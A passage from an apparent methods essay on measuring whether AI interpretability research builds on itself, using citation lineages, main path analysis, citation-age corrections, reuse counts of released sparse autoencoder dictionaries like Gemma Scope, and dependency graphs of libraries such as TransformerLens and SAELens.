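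Reading the papers gave a more favourable picture. Two of the researchers sorted 585 papers by theme from their titles and abstracts. The citation network supplied 556 of the papers, and survey respondents had named the other 29. Of these, 456 were from outside interpretability and had a separate Semantic Scholar label indicating that one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers had been "highly influential" on them.

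Over 33% of these papers proposed new methods. For example, some researchers developed ways to reduce bias in language models and cited interpretability papers that had introduced datasets for measuring stereotypes. This is good evidence against the claim that interpretability never leads to new techniques. It doesn't show how often interpretability leads to them, because the sample included only papers that Semantic Scholar had already marked as highly influenced.

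The most-cited papers outside the field depended less on interpretability. Of the top 50, 22 were highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the leading work in natural language processing acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

The spring 2024 survey received 138 responses, 61% of them from people who did not work on interpretability. Most respondents agreed that language processing would have advanced more slowly without interpretability research, but not that progress would have been impossible. Those who knew interpretability best rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. The results probably overstate enthusiasm for the field, because Mosbach and colleagues advertised the survey partly through their own networks and 41% of respondents were PhD students.

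Only a few of the survey answers bear on whether interpretability builds on itself. Among respondents who worked in the field, 91% said that interpretability research gave them ideas for their own, compared with 60% of the others. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since researchers in most fields would presumably say the same. A quarter of the answers about what was missing from the field mentioned a big picture or unified understanding, and another 10% mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods.

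The study's main question was whether interpretability matters to the rest of natural language processing, so most of its evidence concerns influence outside the field, not how interpretability papers build on each other.

The most relevant evidence on accumulation is the 846 citations between interpretability papers at the two conferences. In the wider network, interpretability ranked near the middle of the tracks for citing its own work. But the study didn't report how many of the 846 citations built on the cited paper. Its data are public, so two people could label all 846 by hand with a codebook like the one above. That would give a building-on rate for 2018 to 2023 with no classifier error to correct.

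## Tracing lines of descent through several generations of papers

Suppose two fields each have a founding paper and twelve later papers. In the first field, the later papers each apply the founding method to a new model, and none uses another's results. In the second, each paper extends the one before it. Both fields have twelve building-on citations, but the later papers span one generation in the first field and twelve in the second. To tell the fields apart, we need to trace lineages, which are chains of works in which each builds on the one before.

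In *Go Wide, Go Deep*, Mohapatra, Maiti and colleagues (2019) used a database of about 3.9 million articles and arranged the papers citing each article into a tree, with follow-ups of follow-ups further from the root. The widest level of any tree held 4,892 papers, but the longest branch had only 48 links. As papers gained citations, their trees grew much faster in breadth than in depth. The trees probably understate depth, though, because they leave out any paper that cites a follow-up without also citing the original.

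### Depth, branching and survival

The first step is to use the intent labels to remove every citation that doesn't build on the cited work, because chains of unfiltered citations can drift away from the original paper's topic. In *Citation Cascade and the Evolution of Topic Relevance*, Min, Chen and colleagues (2020) followed ordinary citations through more than 450,000 physics articles and found some chains that ran for over 60 generations. But the overlap in subject codes with the original paper, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from just over 0.5 in the first generation to below 0.1 by about the eighth. After the tenth, it was about the same as in a randomly shuffled network.

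A paper's lineage depth is the number of links in the longest chain of building-on citations that starts from it. The starting paper is numbered 0, and each descendant, taken in order of date, gets one more than the highest number among the works it builds on. The highest number overall is the depth. Min and colleagues used the shortest route to each paper instead. That suits lineages less well, because a new paper often builds on both the founding paper and its latest extension, and the shortest route would put it in the first generation. However, a team can lengthen the longest route by publishing in small steps. Recalculating the depth without links between papers that share an author helps to check for this.

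Branching is the number of direct successors that have successors of their own. Survival is the share of lineages still gaining papers a set number of years after they began. As with the CD index, all three measures should cover a fixed period, such as five years from the founding paper.

Classification errors affect chains more than single citations. In the earlier invented example, a classifier labelled 600 citations as building on the cited work and was right about 375, or 62.5%. If the errors are independent, the chance that every link in a four-link chain it labels is real is 0.625⁴, or about 15%. The classifier finds only 75% of the real links, so it would recover 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of the real four-link chains intact. Someone therefore has to read the text behind every link in any chain that a conclusion depends on.

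### Main path analysis

Main path analysis finds the most heavily travelled route through a citation network. Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian introduced it in 1989, and according to *Order in Innovation* (2023), it was first used to trace the advances that led to the discovery of DNA's structure.

In an invented network of eight papers, B and C build on A, the founding paper. D builds on both B and C, E builds on D, and F and G each build on E. H builds on C. No paper builds on F, G or H, so they are the endpoints. Five routes lead from A to an endpoint: A-B-D-E-F, A-B-D-E-G, A-C-D-E-F, A-C-D-E-G and A-C-H. The next step is to count how many of these routes cross each link.

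| Link | Routes that cross it |
|---|---|
| A to B | 2 |
| A to C | 3 |
| B to D | 2 |
| C to D | 2 |
| C to H | 1 |
| D to E | 4 |
| E to F | 2 |
| E to G | 2 |

The main path is the route whose links have the highest total. A-C-D-E-F scores 3 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11, and so does A-C-D-E-G. The two routes through B score 10, and A-C-H scores 4.

A larger network has too many routes to list, so a program counts them by multiplying. There are two ways to reach D from A and two ways to get from E to an end, so 2 × 2 = 4 routes cross the link between D and E. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025) reports path totals with up to 271 digits in simulated networks of 100,000 papers.

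The example also shows a flaw in the method. D builds on B as much as on C, but the main path leaves out B because C has an extra follow-up, H, that no later paper built on. Price and Evans tested the method on two kinds of artificial network and more than twenty real ones. They found no advantage over taking the longest path, and concluded that either choice leaves out many papers of similar importance. They propose keeping every paper that lies on any of the longest paths, which in the example keeps A to G and drops only H.

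A main path makes a good reading list, but it isn't evidence that a field is cumulative, because the method finds a path in any network that has links. Lineage depth, which is 4 for paper A, is better evidence. Researchers can check it by shuffling the links while keeping each paper's date and number of links, as Min and colleagues did. If the real chains are no deeper than the shuffled ones, their depth may only reflect how many links the field has.

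### Whether current topics draw on founding ones

Dynamic community detection follows whole topics, rather than individual papers as lineages do. It finds groups of papers that are densely linked by citations and tracks how the groups change from year to year. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, applied it to explainable AI. They started with 5,119 papers on the subject and added every paper that cited, or was cited by, at least two of them, which produced a network of 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations.

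For each year, a program grouped all the papers published up to then. It treated groups from different years as the same topic if they shared enough papers, and so recorded when topics appeared, split, merged or dissolved. Cunningham and Greene identified founding topics as long-lived groups that linked many others between 2000 and 2010, and current topics as large, coherent groups whose papers were on average no more than six years old. They then divided the number of citations between each pair of topics by the number of possible pairs of papers.

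Of the 435 topics found, 163 had dissolved before 2023. Current topics drew on founding ones to a limited and varying extent. Computer vision topics, for example, relied more on recent central topics than on founding ones.

This is weak support for the sceptics. A topic can dissolve because it succeeded. The group on regression models, for example, broke up as papers in many other topics came to cite its papers. The score also depends on the size of the groups. If each of 100 current papers cites one founding paper, the score is 2% when the founding topic has 50 papers and 0.5% when it has 200. Many of the founding topics also come from statistics, computer science and psychology, so neglecting them is different from neglecting earlier interpretability research. One founding topic that does belong to interpretability, extracting readable rules from neural networks, split off from other neural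 network research before 2005 and was still growing long afterwards.

The study also counted only direct citations between topics, which can change the result. Meng and colleagues found a decline in how often physicists cite founding work, but it disappeared once they also counted papers that cited the work through another paper. Part of that difference is automatic, since the number of possible intermediate papers grows every year. For interpretability, it would be better to run the method only on citations that show one paper building on another, choose founding topics from the interpretability list, and report direct and indirect links separately.

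### The age of cited work

Citation age is the number of years between a paper and a work it cites. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, calculated it for about 300,000 preprints. Between 2013 and 2022, the average fell from 10.9 years to 6.2 in natural language processing and rose from 10.3 to 13.7 in one branch of particle physics. Rapid growth can lower a field's average citation age because most of the papers available to cite are new, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that AI researchers are forgetting older work.

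Suppose a field published 100 papers in 2021 and doubled its output every year, reaching 800 in 2024 (invented figures). If authors in 2025 chose references at random from these 1,500 papers, the average age would be

(4 × 100 + 3 × 200 + 2 × 400 + 1 × 800) / 1,500 ≈ 1.73 years.

It would be 2.5 years in a field with the same output every year. The first group of authors appears to prefer new work, but neither group does.

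Reisz, Servedio and colleagues (2022), in *Loss of sustainability in scientific work*, correct for this by dividing the citations that each year's papers received by the number they would have received if every earlier paper were equally likely to be cited. Random citing gives a ratio of 1 for every year. Here is the growing field again, with 3,000 invented citations from 2025:

| Year of cited paper | Papers | Expected citations | Observed citations | Ratio |
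|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1.50 |
| 2022 | 200 | 400 | 480 | 1.20 |
| 2023 | 400 | 800 | 800 | 1.00 |
| 2024 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,420 | 0.89 |

The average observed age is 1.89 years, above the expected 1.73, so these authors favour older work. In the steady field, random citing gives an average of 2.5 years, so an observed average of 2.2 would mean that its authors favour recent work, even though 2.2 is higher than 1.89. Reisz and colleagues are the better source for this correction, because the formula printed in *Keeping Score* (Oppenlaender and Hosio, 2025), a study of research on human-computer interaction, gives only the expected count and leaves out the division.

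Random citing is a baseline for comparison, not an ideal. When Reisz and colleagues applied the correction to about 600,000 physics papers, they still found a strong preference for work less than ten years old. Some preference for recent work is therefore normal, even in a field that few people would say fails to build on earlier work.

Researchers dispute how much of the fall in citation age in AI comes from growth. Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall to the speed at which these fields produce new knowledge, but they didn't compare it with random citing. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagree that growth is the cause. They divided citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and the decline in language processing only shrank from 12.8% to 10.4%. This is a poor correction because the divisor rises as a field grows, which makes citation age in later years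 look even lower.

Steady growth in the literature can't explain the fall in the average age of references either. *Science of science* (2022) describes a model by Leo Egghe in which a literature grows exponentially and authors cite at random. In this model, the average age rises over time because there is more history to cite. Accelerating growth could lower it, and so could a real shift towards citing newer work. To tell these two causes apart, we would need to compare the references with the papers available each year.

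The same caution applies to AI topics close to interpretability. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that 2025 papers on reward models, which score a model's answers during training, cite work that is 3.6 years old on average. The average for papers on evaluation metrics is 5.0 years. The gap may be partly due to the shorter history of reward models.

For interpretability, the pool of available papers should include the recovered blog posts, and measuring age in months makes sense. Building-on citations will probably look younger than the full reference list, because Nguyen and Eger found that the references with the most influence on a paper were on average 0.8 years younger than the rest. A low citation age doesn't imply a break with the past, since a paper that extends last year's work has a citation age of one year even if it comes at the end of a ten-year lineage.

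### One lineage, checked link by link

We can trace the 2022 circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, which Gao compared with newer circuits, back to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models. This technique measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular component.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generalised it into path patching. They replaced the activations along one path through the model GPT-2 small with activations from a different sentence and measured how much the output changed. Working backwards from the output, they identified the circuit's attention heads, which move information between words.

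That search took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated part of it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. They checked it against circuits that people had already worked out. In one case, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026) built ACDC into a software toolkit.

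The table gives the main links and some side branches, judged by the text of the citing paper:

| Citing paper | Cited paper | What the citing paper does | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Vig and colleagues (2020) | Generalises the method | Extension |
| Conmy and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Adopts the definition of a circuit, checks ACDC against the known circuit, automates the search | Use and extension |
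| *CircuitKIT* | Conmy and colleagues | Implements ACDC | Use |
| Wang and colleagues | Elhage and colleagues (2021) | Adopts the notation, finds induction heads in the new circuit | Use |
| Wang and colleagues | Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) | Notes a different definition of a circuit | Mention |
| Conmy and colleagues | Elhage and colleagues (2021) | Credits a common way of drawing connections | Mention |

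The first three rows form a chain of four generations, with a depth of 3. There is at least one other branch, in which *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reuses the name-completion task to study why GPT-2 small sometimes gets it wrong.

A longer chain of papers probably runs through two faster methods, edge attribution patching (EAP) and its successor, EAP-IG. EAP estimates the effect of every connection at once. *Query Circuits* (2025) timed it at under 10 seconds on a task that took ACDC about five hours. EAP can underestimate a connection's effect when the model's output responds little to small changes around the original input. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), EAP-IG addresses this by averaging over several points between the original input and an altered one. *MINAR* (2026) then adapted both methods to graph neural networks, which process networks of connected items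 instead of text.

That chain has six generations if every link holds. The steps from ACDC to EAP and from EAP to EAP-IG are provisional because the evidence for them comes from later papers' descriptions, and they still need to be checked in the papers that introduced EAP and EAP-IG. EAP may only have been compared with ACDC, not built on it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that EAP beat ACDC at recovering known circuits, but that doesn't show that EAP was derived from ACDC.

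The lineage is still active. In November 2026, *The Tangled Web They Weave* ran ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG to check whether their results agreed with those of a new method. The codebook counts this use as a comparison, so the paper doesn't add a generation.

This is good evidence that interpretability can build on itself, since researchers fixed a specific fault at several of the steps, but it is weaker evidence about the field as a whole. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the 2022 circuit paper and the ACDC paper, so removing links between papers that share an author would break the checked chain in the middle. Also, most of the improvement was in the method of finding circuits rather than in the understanding of any particular model.

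Later papers can also inherit errors from earlier ones. Conmy and colleagues treated the 2022 circuit as the correct answer when scoring algorithms, although Wang and colleagues had reported that it failed their hardest tests. An algorithm that found a more accurate circuit could therefore have received a lower score.

This lineage was also easy to find because it is well known, and almost any field has a few like it. A fairer test would be to pick 50 interpretability papers from 2020 at random, trace the descendants of each, and report how many have second-generation descendants.

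## Counting reuse of released dictionaries and other trained artifacts

Loading someone else's trained artifact is stronger evidence of dependence than citing a paper. For example, a researcher can't report which features in another group's dictionary respond to dates without loading that dictionary.

Interpretability researchers release several kinds of trained artifact besides sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to predict the output of one model component from that component's input. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for several layers. Some groups also release probes and steering vectors. Many dictionaries come with feature labels, which are short descriptions that a language model writes after reading passages that activate a feature.

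Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries from many groups, lets visitors read these labels, see the passages and steer a model with a feature. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that visitors could search more than 64 million features from ten versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The site also has a demo that uses a direction found by Anthropic's researchers to keep a Llama model from drifting out of its assistant persona.

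### Download counts

Download counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A model on Hugging Face can consist of many files, so the site counts only requests for certain ones, by default small configuration files such as config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for such a file counts as a download, even one that only asks for the file's details. A student who runs a script 300 times could therefore add 300 downloads, while a team of 12 that keeps one copy on a shared disk might add only one. For datasets, everything that one IP address downloads within five minutes counts as one download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, so model and dataset counts aren't comparable.

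Automated requests can inflate download counts. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user asked why a private model that nobody had used showed about 11 downloads. The reply confirmed that Hugging Face's own inference service was adding to the count.

Hugging Face's counts leave out other downloads entirely. A reply in the thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero* explains that a model without a recognised configuration file can look unused even if people download its weights. This affects dictionaries too. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of the three that the user seonglae posted for Llama 3.1 8B. All-time totals can even shrink, as users reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, and nobody in the thread could confirm why.

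People can also use a dictionary without downloading it. Around April 2025, Hugging Face showed five downloads of Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B in the previous month. That November, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced that the site now hosted the model with Goodfire's dictionary, "by popular demand". The Hugging Face count doesn't include people who study the features on Neuronpedia.

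Hosted access can also end. Goodfire retired its own demo and API for the model in February 2026, according to a note on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The downloadable copy isn't a perfect substitute, because Goodfire removed features it considered toxic before releasing it.

### Metadata, code and statements in papers

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model it came from in the upload's metadata, but this works less well for dictionaries. In late 2024, the page for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, a set of dictionaries for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, listed a library, a paper and a licence but no base model. A program that relied on the base model field would not connect the dictionaries to Gemma 2.

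The accompanying text can also be wrong. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* contains dictionaries for the 4-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3, but an example on its page describes one folder as holding dictionaries for the 270-million-parameter base version. The sentence was probably copied from another page, and a program that relied on it would record the wrong parent model.

Public code is better evidence, because it shows a particular program loading a particular artifact. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) searched for code that contains both a line importing a library and a call loading a pretrained model. The same search works for dictionaries, since the usual loading call names both the release and the dictionary. Such searches can cover many projects; in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues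 (2026) found 169,314 applications on GitHub that explicitly load models from Hugging Face.

A code search misses private code and scripts that fetch the files directly. It also picks up copies of tutorials, which show that someone tried a dictionary but not that any research depends on it. Code that loads a dictionary may also use it incorrectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries from five releases, and several needed the activations prepared differently. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 require the user to centre and rescale the activations first. The makers of Qwen Scope, a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, filtered out unusually large activations without specifying the cutoff, so the study tried three.

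Precise statements in papers are the best evidence that research depends on an artifact. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the name of the release and the path to the files it used. Other papers name only the suite, which may contain dozens of dictionaries for the same layer, so two papers that both use "Gemma Scope" may have no features in common. Some papers may not declare their use at all, for example if a researcher picks a feature on Neuronpedia and never says whose dictionary it came from. Neuronpedia's *7-GEMMASCOPE-RES-65K* page gives the exact Hugging Face path of the dictionary it displays, so researchers could easily include it in their papers.

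### Family trees of models

Researchers have studied the reuse of whole models far more than the reuse of dictionaries. In the largest study, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used metadata to build family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking each parent model to the models made from it.

In one example, a Granite model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantizations, which are compressed copies of the same model. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned versions, had children of their own. A raw count of descendants would therefore overstate how much others had built on the model. Copies of a dictionary in another file format would inflate a reuse count in the same way.

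Documentation gets shorter over successive generations of derived models. A parent model's card, the page that describes it, was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had cards whose wording marked them as automatically generated. Methods that depend on documentation are therefore likely to work worst on the longest chains.

In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) started with 2,975 models used by applications on Hugging Face and followed fine-tuning links in both directions until they had 109,211 models. Most fine-tuning chains were short, with a depth of 0, 1 or 2, although one involving a Cohere model reached 40. As with papers, small steps can make a chain longer, for example if a developer uploads every round of training as a new model.

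Reuse was also concentrated, with 90.1% of the models descending from just 161. But Ma and colleagues started from models that applications already used, so this figure describes the families of those models, not Hugging Face as a whole. Even among the 2,975 starting models, 2,059 appeared in only one application.

Datasets looked much less connected. Ma and colleagues found a parent or child for only 68 of 2,406 datasets (2.8%), which they attribute more to poor record-keeping than to a lack of reuse. Dictionary reuse is probably poorly recorded too, since makers have no standard way to document what a dictionary came from or what people later made with it.

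### Recovering scattered ancestors

Fine-tuning is one way for a model to depend on another. Developers also use models to write and filter training data and to grade answers, and they often disclose these uses in several different places. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them, only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

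Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) automated the search in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* Their system, ModSleuth, has an AI agent read a model's technical report, code and dataset pages and record each dependency with supporting text. The agent then repeats this for each dependency it finds. ModSleuth recovered 1,060 dependencies for four model releases, in chains of up to eight steps. For example, it traced some of the training data for the model DR Tulu through the system ScholarQA to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

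In several cases, ModSleuth found dependencies that the developers hadn't known about. It pieces together scattered disclosures, so it can't detect ancestors that nobody disclosed, and its counts are minimums.

Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) did similar work by hand for 15 model families in *Model Maps*, and recorded 2,778 dependencies in chains of up to nine steps. Their map of a single family, Olmo 3, has 1,357 dependencies, more than ModSleuth found across all four of its releases. This is probably partly because the two projects used different rules for what to include. *Model Maps* included websites and the benchmarks used to test the final model, for example. Dependency counts are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what they include.

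Two of ModSleuth's rules would suit interpretability. The first is to leave out baseline comparisons, as the codebook for citations does. The second is to attach each claim to the most specific name that the evidence supports, which may be "Olmo 3", "Olmo 3 32B" or one exact file. For dictionaries, the levels could be the suite, the release for one model, and the individual dictionary with its layer and size. A paper that names only the suite would then count as reuse of the suite, and nobody would have to guess which dictionary the paper used.

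### Why dictionaries expire

A dictionary can't be reused as widely as a model because it usually works with only one model. Each of its directions is a list of numbers as long as the model's activation vectors, which have 2,304 entries in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Another model's vectors often have a different length, and even when the length is the same, the numbers don't refer to the same things.

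Dictionaries for closely related models are a partial exception. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's suite of dictionaries for Gemma 3. The team made the dictionaries for the chat models by further training the ones for the base models, because earlier work at DeepMind had found that most features carry over from base to chat models. They also started their crosscoders from dictionaries for single layers. In both cases the team built one artifact from another, but these chains of reuse are short and stay within one team.

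The dictionary suite for Gemma 3 used the Gemma 2 suite's training method and adapted its code and tutorial, but did not reuse its dictionaries. Counting only reused weights would miss this connection, even though most of the know-how carried over. Five of the new suite's six authors had also worked on the first, so this is still a team building on its own work.

A dictionary stays useful as long as researchers study the model it was made for, even after newer models come out. GPT-2 dates from 2019, yet two of the 2026 papers discussed here load dictionaries for it. Neuronpedia has also kept adding dictionaries as newer tools arrive. A May 2026 post on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, introduced a new tool called natural language autoencoders and also announced more sparse autoencoders.

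Software developers also keep using the same models. Banyongrakkul and colleagues followed 323 projects and found that the models in use changed between only 406 of 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases. Developers tended to add models instead of replacing them. Research papers don't get new releases, so reuse in research can fall much faster.

Fewer papers may load a model's released dictionaries because researchers have moved to another model, not because they have rejected dictionaries. To distinguish the two, a researcher can divide the number of papers that load a released dictionary by the number that study the model at all. In an invented example, 200 papers study Gemma 2 in one year and 50 of them load a released dictionary. The next year, 80 papers study it and 24 load one. Reuse has fallen by about half, but the share of papers that load a dictionary has risen from 25% to 30%.

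### Following Gemma Scope

The first Gemma Scope is a good release to follow because Google DeepMind intended it for outside researchers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a full suite of dictionaries had limited research outside industry. Their suite covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. Google DeepMind announced and released it on 31 July 2024 (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope*, 2024).

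In the paper on the second suite, McDougall and colleagues say they were encouraged by the open-source research that the first one had made possible, but they give no count of it. The team had given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, as it acknowledged in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, but still released the second suite.

Five papers from 2026 show how differently researchers use the two suites. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* describes Gemma Scope 2 in its background section, which alone counts only as a mention. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses the second suite's dictionaries to check whether public feature labels still hold when text changes language, script or wording. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* takes dictionaries from both suites, with their labels, from Neuronpedia.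 The other two are the papers on massive activations and natural gradient flow.

| Paper | Month in 2026 | What it does with Gemma Scope | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* | May | Describes the second suite | Background |
| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | June | Audits labels in three Gemma 3 models | Test |
| *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* | July | Studies features from both suites | Use and test |
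| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* | October | Sets the first suite beside newly trained dictionaries | Comparison |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | November | Measures how well both suites reconstruct activations | Test |

All five papers would count equally as citations, but only four clearly load a dictionary, and only three use it for more than comparison with their own. Calling any of this outside reuse would also require checking the authors' employers and past collaborations. The five papers were chosen because they discuss Gemma Scope, so they can't be used to estimate a reuse rate for the field.

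The sample does show that the first suite was still useful more than two years after its release, when its successor was already available. But all four papers that load a dictionary are about dictionaries, features or labels, and none mainly uses Gemma Scope to find out something else about a language model. A larger study could test whether this pattern holds in a random sample. If it does, sceptics could fairly say that the tool is used mainly by people studying it, though defenders could answer that testing a shared artifact is one way a field corrects itself.

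*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* is at the end of a longer chain, since it used both Google's dictionaries and the labels Neuronpedia produced for their features. Neuronpedia's own use of the dictionaries is a borderline case of outside reuse. Its developers don't work for Google, but McDougall and colleagues thank them for their help with the second suite, and a strict rule would exclude anyone named in the makers' acknowledgements. Neuronpedia refreshed its Gemma Scope labels in late 2025, so a paper that relies on them should give the date it collected them.

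These papers are too recent to have many follow-ups. A fuller study would start with the first papers to load Gemma Scope after July 2024, leave out those by its makers and their colleagues, and then read the papers that cite the rest.

### Three measures of outside reuse

Such a study needs three measures:

- The outside reuse rate is the share of released artifacts that at least one outside group has used in published research within a fixed period, such as two years.
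- Time to first outside reuse is the number of months from an artifact's release to the first such publication.
- Second-order reuse is the share of those outside papers that a further group has built on.

Reuse is second-order only if the follow-up builds on the outside paper's result. A follow-up that only loads the same dictionary is another first-order use. The group doing the follow-up should also be separate from both the artifact's makers and the outside paper's authors.

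A suite is best counted as one artifact. If Google released hundreds of dictionaries and outsiders used 20 of them, counting each dictionary separately would make a successful release look mostly unused.

Here are five invented suites, each followed for 24 months, with another year for follow-ups to appear:

| Suite | First outside reuse | Outside papers | Outside papers that another group built on |
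|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 3 | 10 | 4 |
| B | Month 8 | 4 | 1 |
| C | Month 14 | 1 | 0 |
| D | None | 0 | 0 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Outsiders used three of the five suites, so the outside reuse rate is 60%. Five of the 15 outside papers led to further work, so second-order reuse is 33%.

The average time to first reuse is too low if it leaves out suites that nobody used. For suites A, B and C, it is (3 + 8 + 14) / 3, or about 8 months. The median for all five is 14 months, since D and E would each take more than 24. If the suites have been available for different lengths of time, a researcher can use survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts each suite only for the months in which someone could have observed its reuse.

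The measures are most informative together. A field with a high outside reuse rate and little second-order reuse would have popular tools, but later work would rarely build on the results obtained with them. Many second-order uses would be better evidence that the field builds on itself, even if the first reuse came slowly.

A companion count should include papers that train a new dictionary for a model when they could have used an existing one for the same purpose. Someone has to judge this by reading why each paper trained its own. The paper on natural gradient flow, for example, would not count, because it trained new dictionaries for Gemma 2 to test a new training method, with Gemma Scope as the comparison.

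## Measuring the upkeep, abandonment and dependencies of software libraries

Researchers usually load dictionaries and transcoders through a software library, and a mistake in the library can affect every result made with it. One such library, circuit-tracer, draws graphs of the computation behind a model's answer. Each graph includes "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. In January 2026, circuit-tracer's developers announced on its *Releases* page that these nodes had been too large in some graphs of Llama and Gemma models, and published a fix.

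Sharing the library exposed many groups to the same mistake, but it also let a single correction reach them. If each group had written its own version of the tool, people might have had to find similar mistakes many times. Shared corrections depend on somebody maintaining the library, so a test of whether interpretability research builds on itself should measure which libraries depend on which and how long people keep them working.

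### The main libraries

The oldest of the well-known libraries come from work on image models. Google researchers released Lucid in 2018 to generate images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. They wrote it for TensorFlow, a neural network framework that most researchers have since left for PyTorch. Facebook released Captum for PyTorch in 2019. It mainly calculates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

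Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022 after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. In the library's documentation, Nanda recalls being extremely frustrated by the lack of open tools for studying a model's internals.

Two other libraries, nnsight and pyvene, do a similar job for a wider range of models. nnsight lets researchers read or change values inside any PyTorch model with ordinary Python code. If the model is too large for their own computer, the same code can run on servers belonging to NDIF, the project behind nnsight. *pyvene*, by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, introduces the library of that name, which lets researchers describe an intervention on a model in a standard format, then save it and share it on Hugging Face.

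SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote circuit-tracer with mentors from the company.

### Drawing the dependency graph

Every Python package has a file that lists the other packages it needs. DepScope's *sae-lens* (2026) reproduces the 14-entry list for SAELens 6.43.0. The list includes TransformerLens, version 2.16.1 or later, and mamba-lens, a package for models with the Mamba architecture. The mamba-lens dependency is optional because its entry carries the condition `extra == "mamba"`, which tells the installer to fetch it only if the user asks for that extra.

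| Package | Date | Package it needs | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens 6.43.0 | May 2026 | TransformerLens | Required |
| SAELens 6.43.0 | May 2026 | mamba-lens | Optional |
| circuit-tracer 0.3.0 | January 2026 | TransformerLens or nnsight | Installs both, but can run with either |
| TransformerLens 3.1.0 | April 2026 | None of the other main libraries | None |

The last row comes from DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026), which lists mostly general-purpose dependencies such as PyTorch. Smaller interpretability packages depend on the same two libraries. For example, DepScope's *auto-circuit* page lists TransformerLens as a dependency, and its *interpreto* page lists nnsight.

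The graph needs dates because the links change. Before January 2026, circuit-tracer ran only on TransformerLens, so a serious fault in TransformerLens would have stopped it from working. With version 0.3.0, users could switch to nnsight. A graph without dates would either miss the nnsight link or suggest it had always existed.

Automated dependency lists can mislabel required packages as optional. TransformerLens needs numpy, a package for numerical calculations, but the required version depends on the user's version of Python. Ecosyste.ms' *transformer-lens* page for version 1.16.0 marks all three numpy entries as optional, because each applies only to some users. A program that excluded optional dependencies would wrongly omit numpy.

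A required dependency can also overstate how much people rely on a package. Everyone who installs SAELens also gets TransformerLens, but some may never use it. According to the SAELens documentation, its sparse autoencoders work with nnsight or any other way of extracting activations in PyTorch. To find out who uses TransformerLens, a researcher has to search users' code for calls to it.

Package names also need checking. The circuit-tracer project belongs to Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. But the package named circuit-tracer on PyPI, the main Python package index, was published from another account's copy of the code as of version 0.5.0, according to its page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. Download and dependency figures for that package may not describe the original project.

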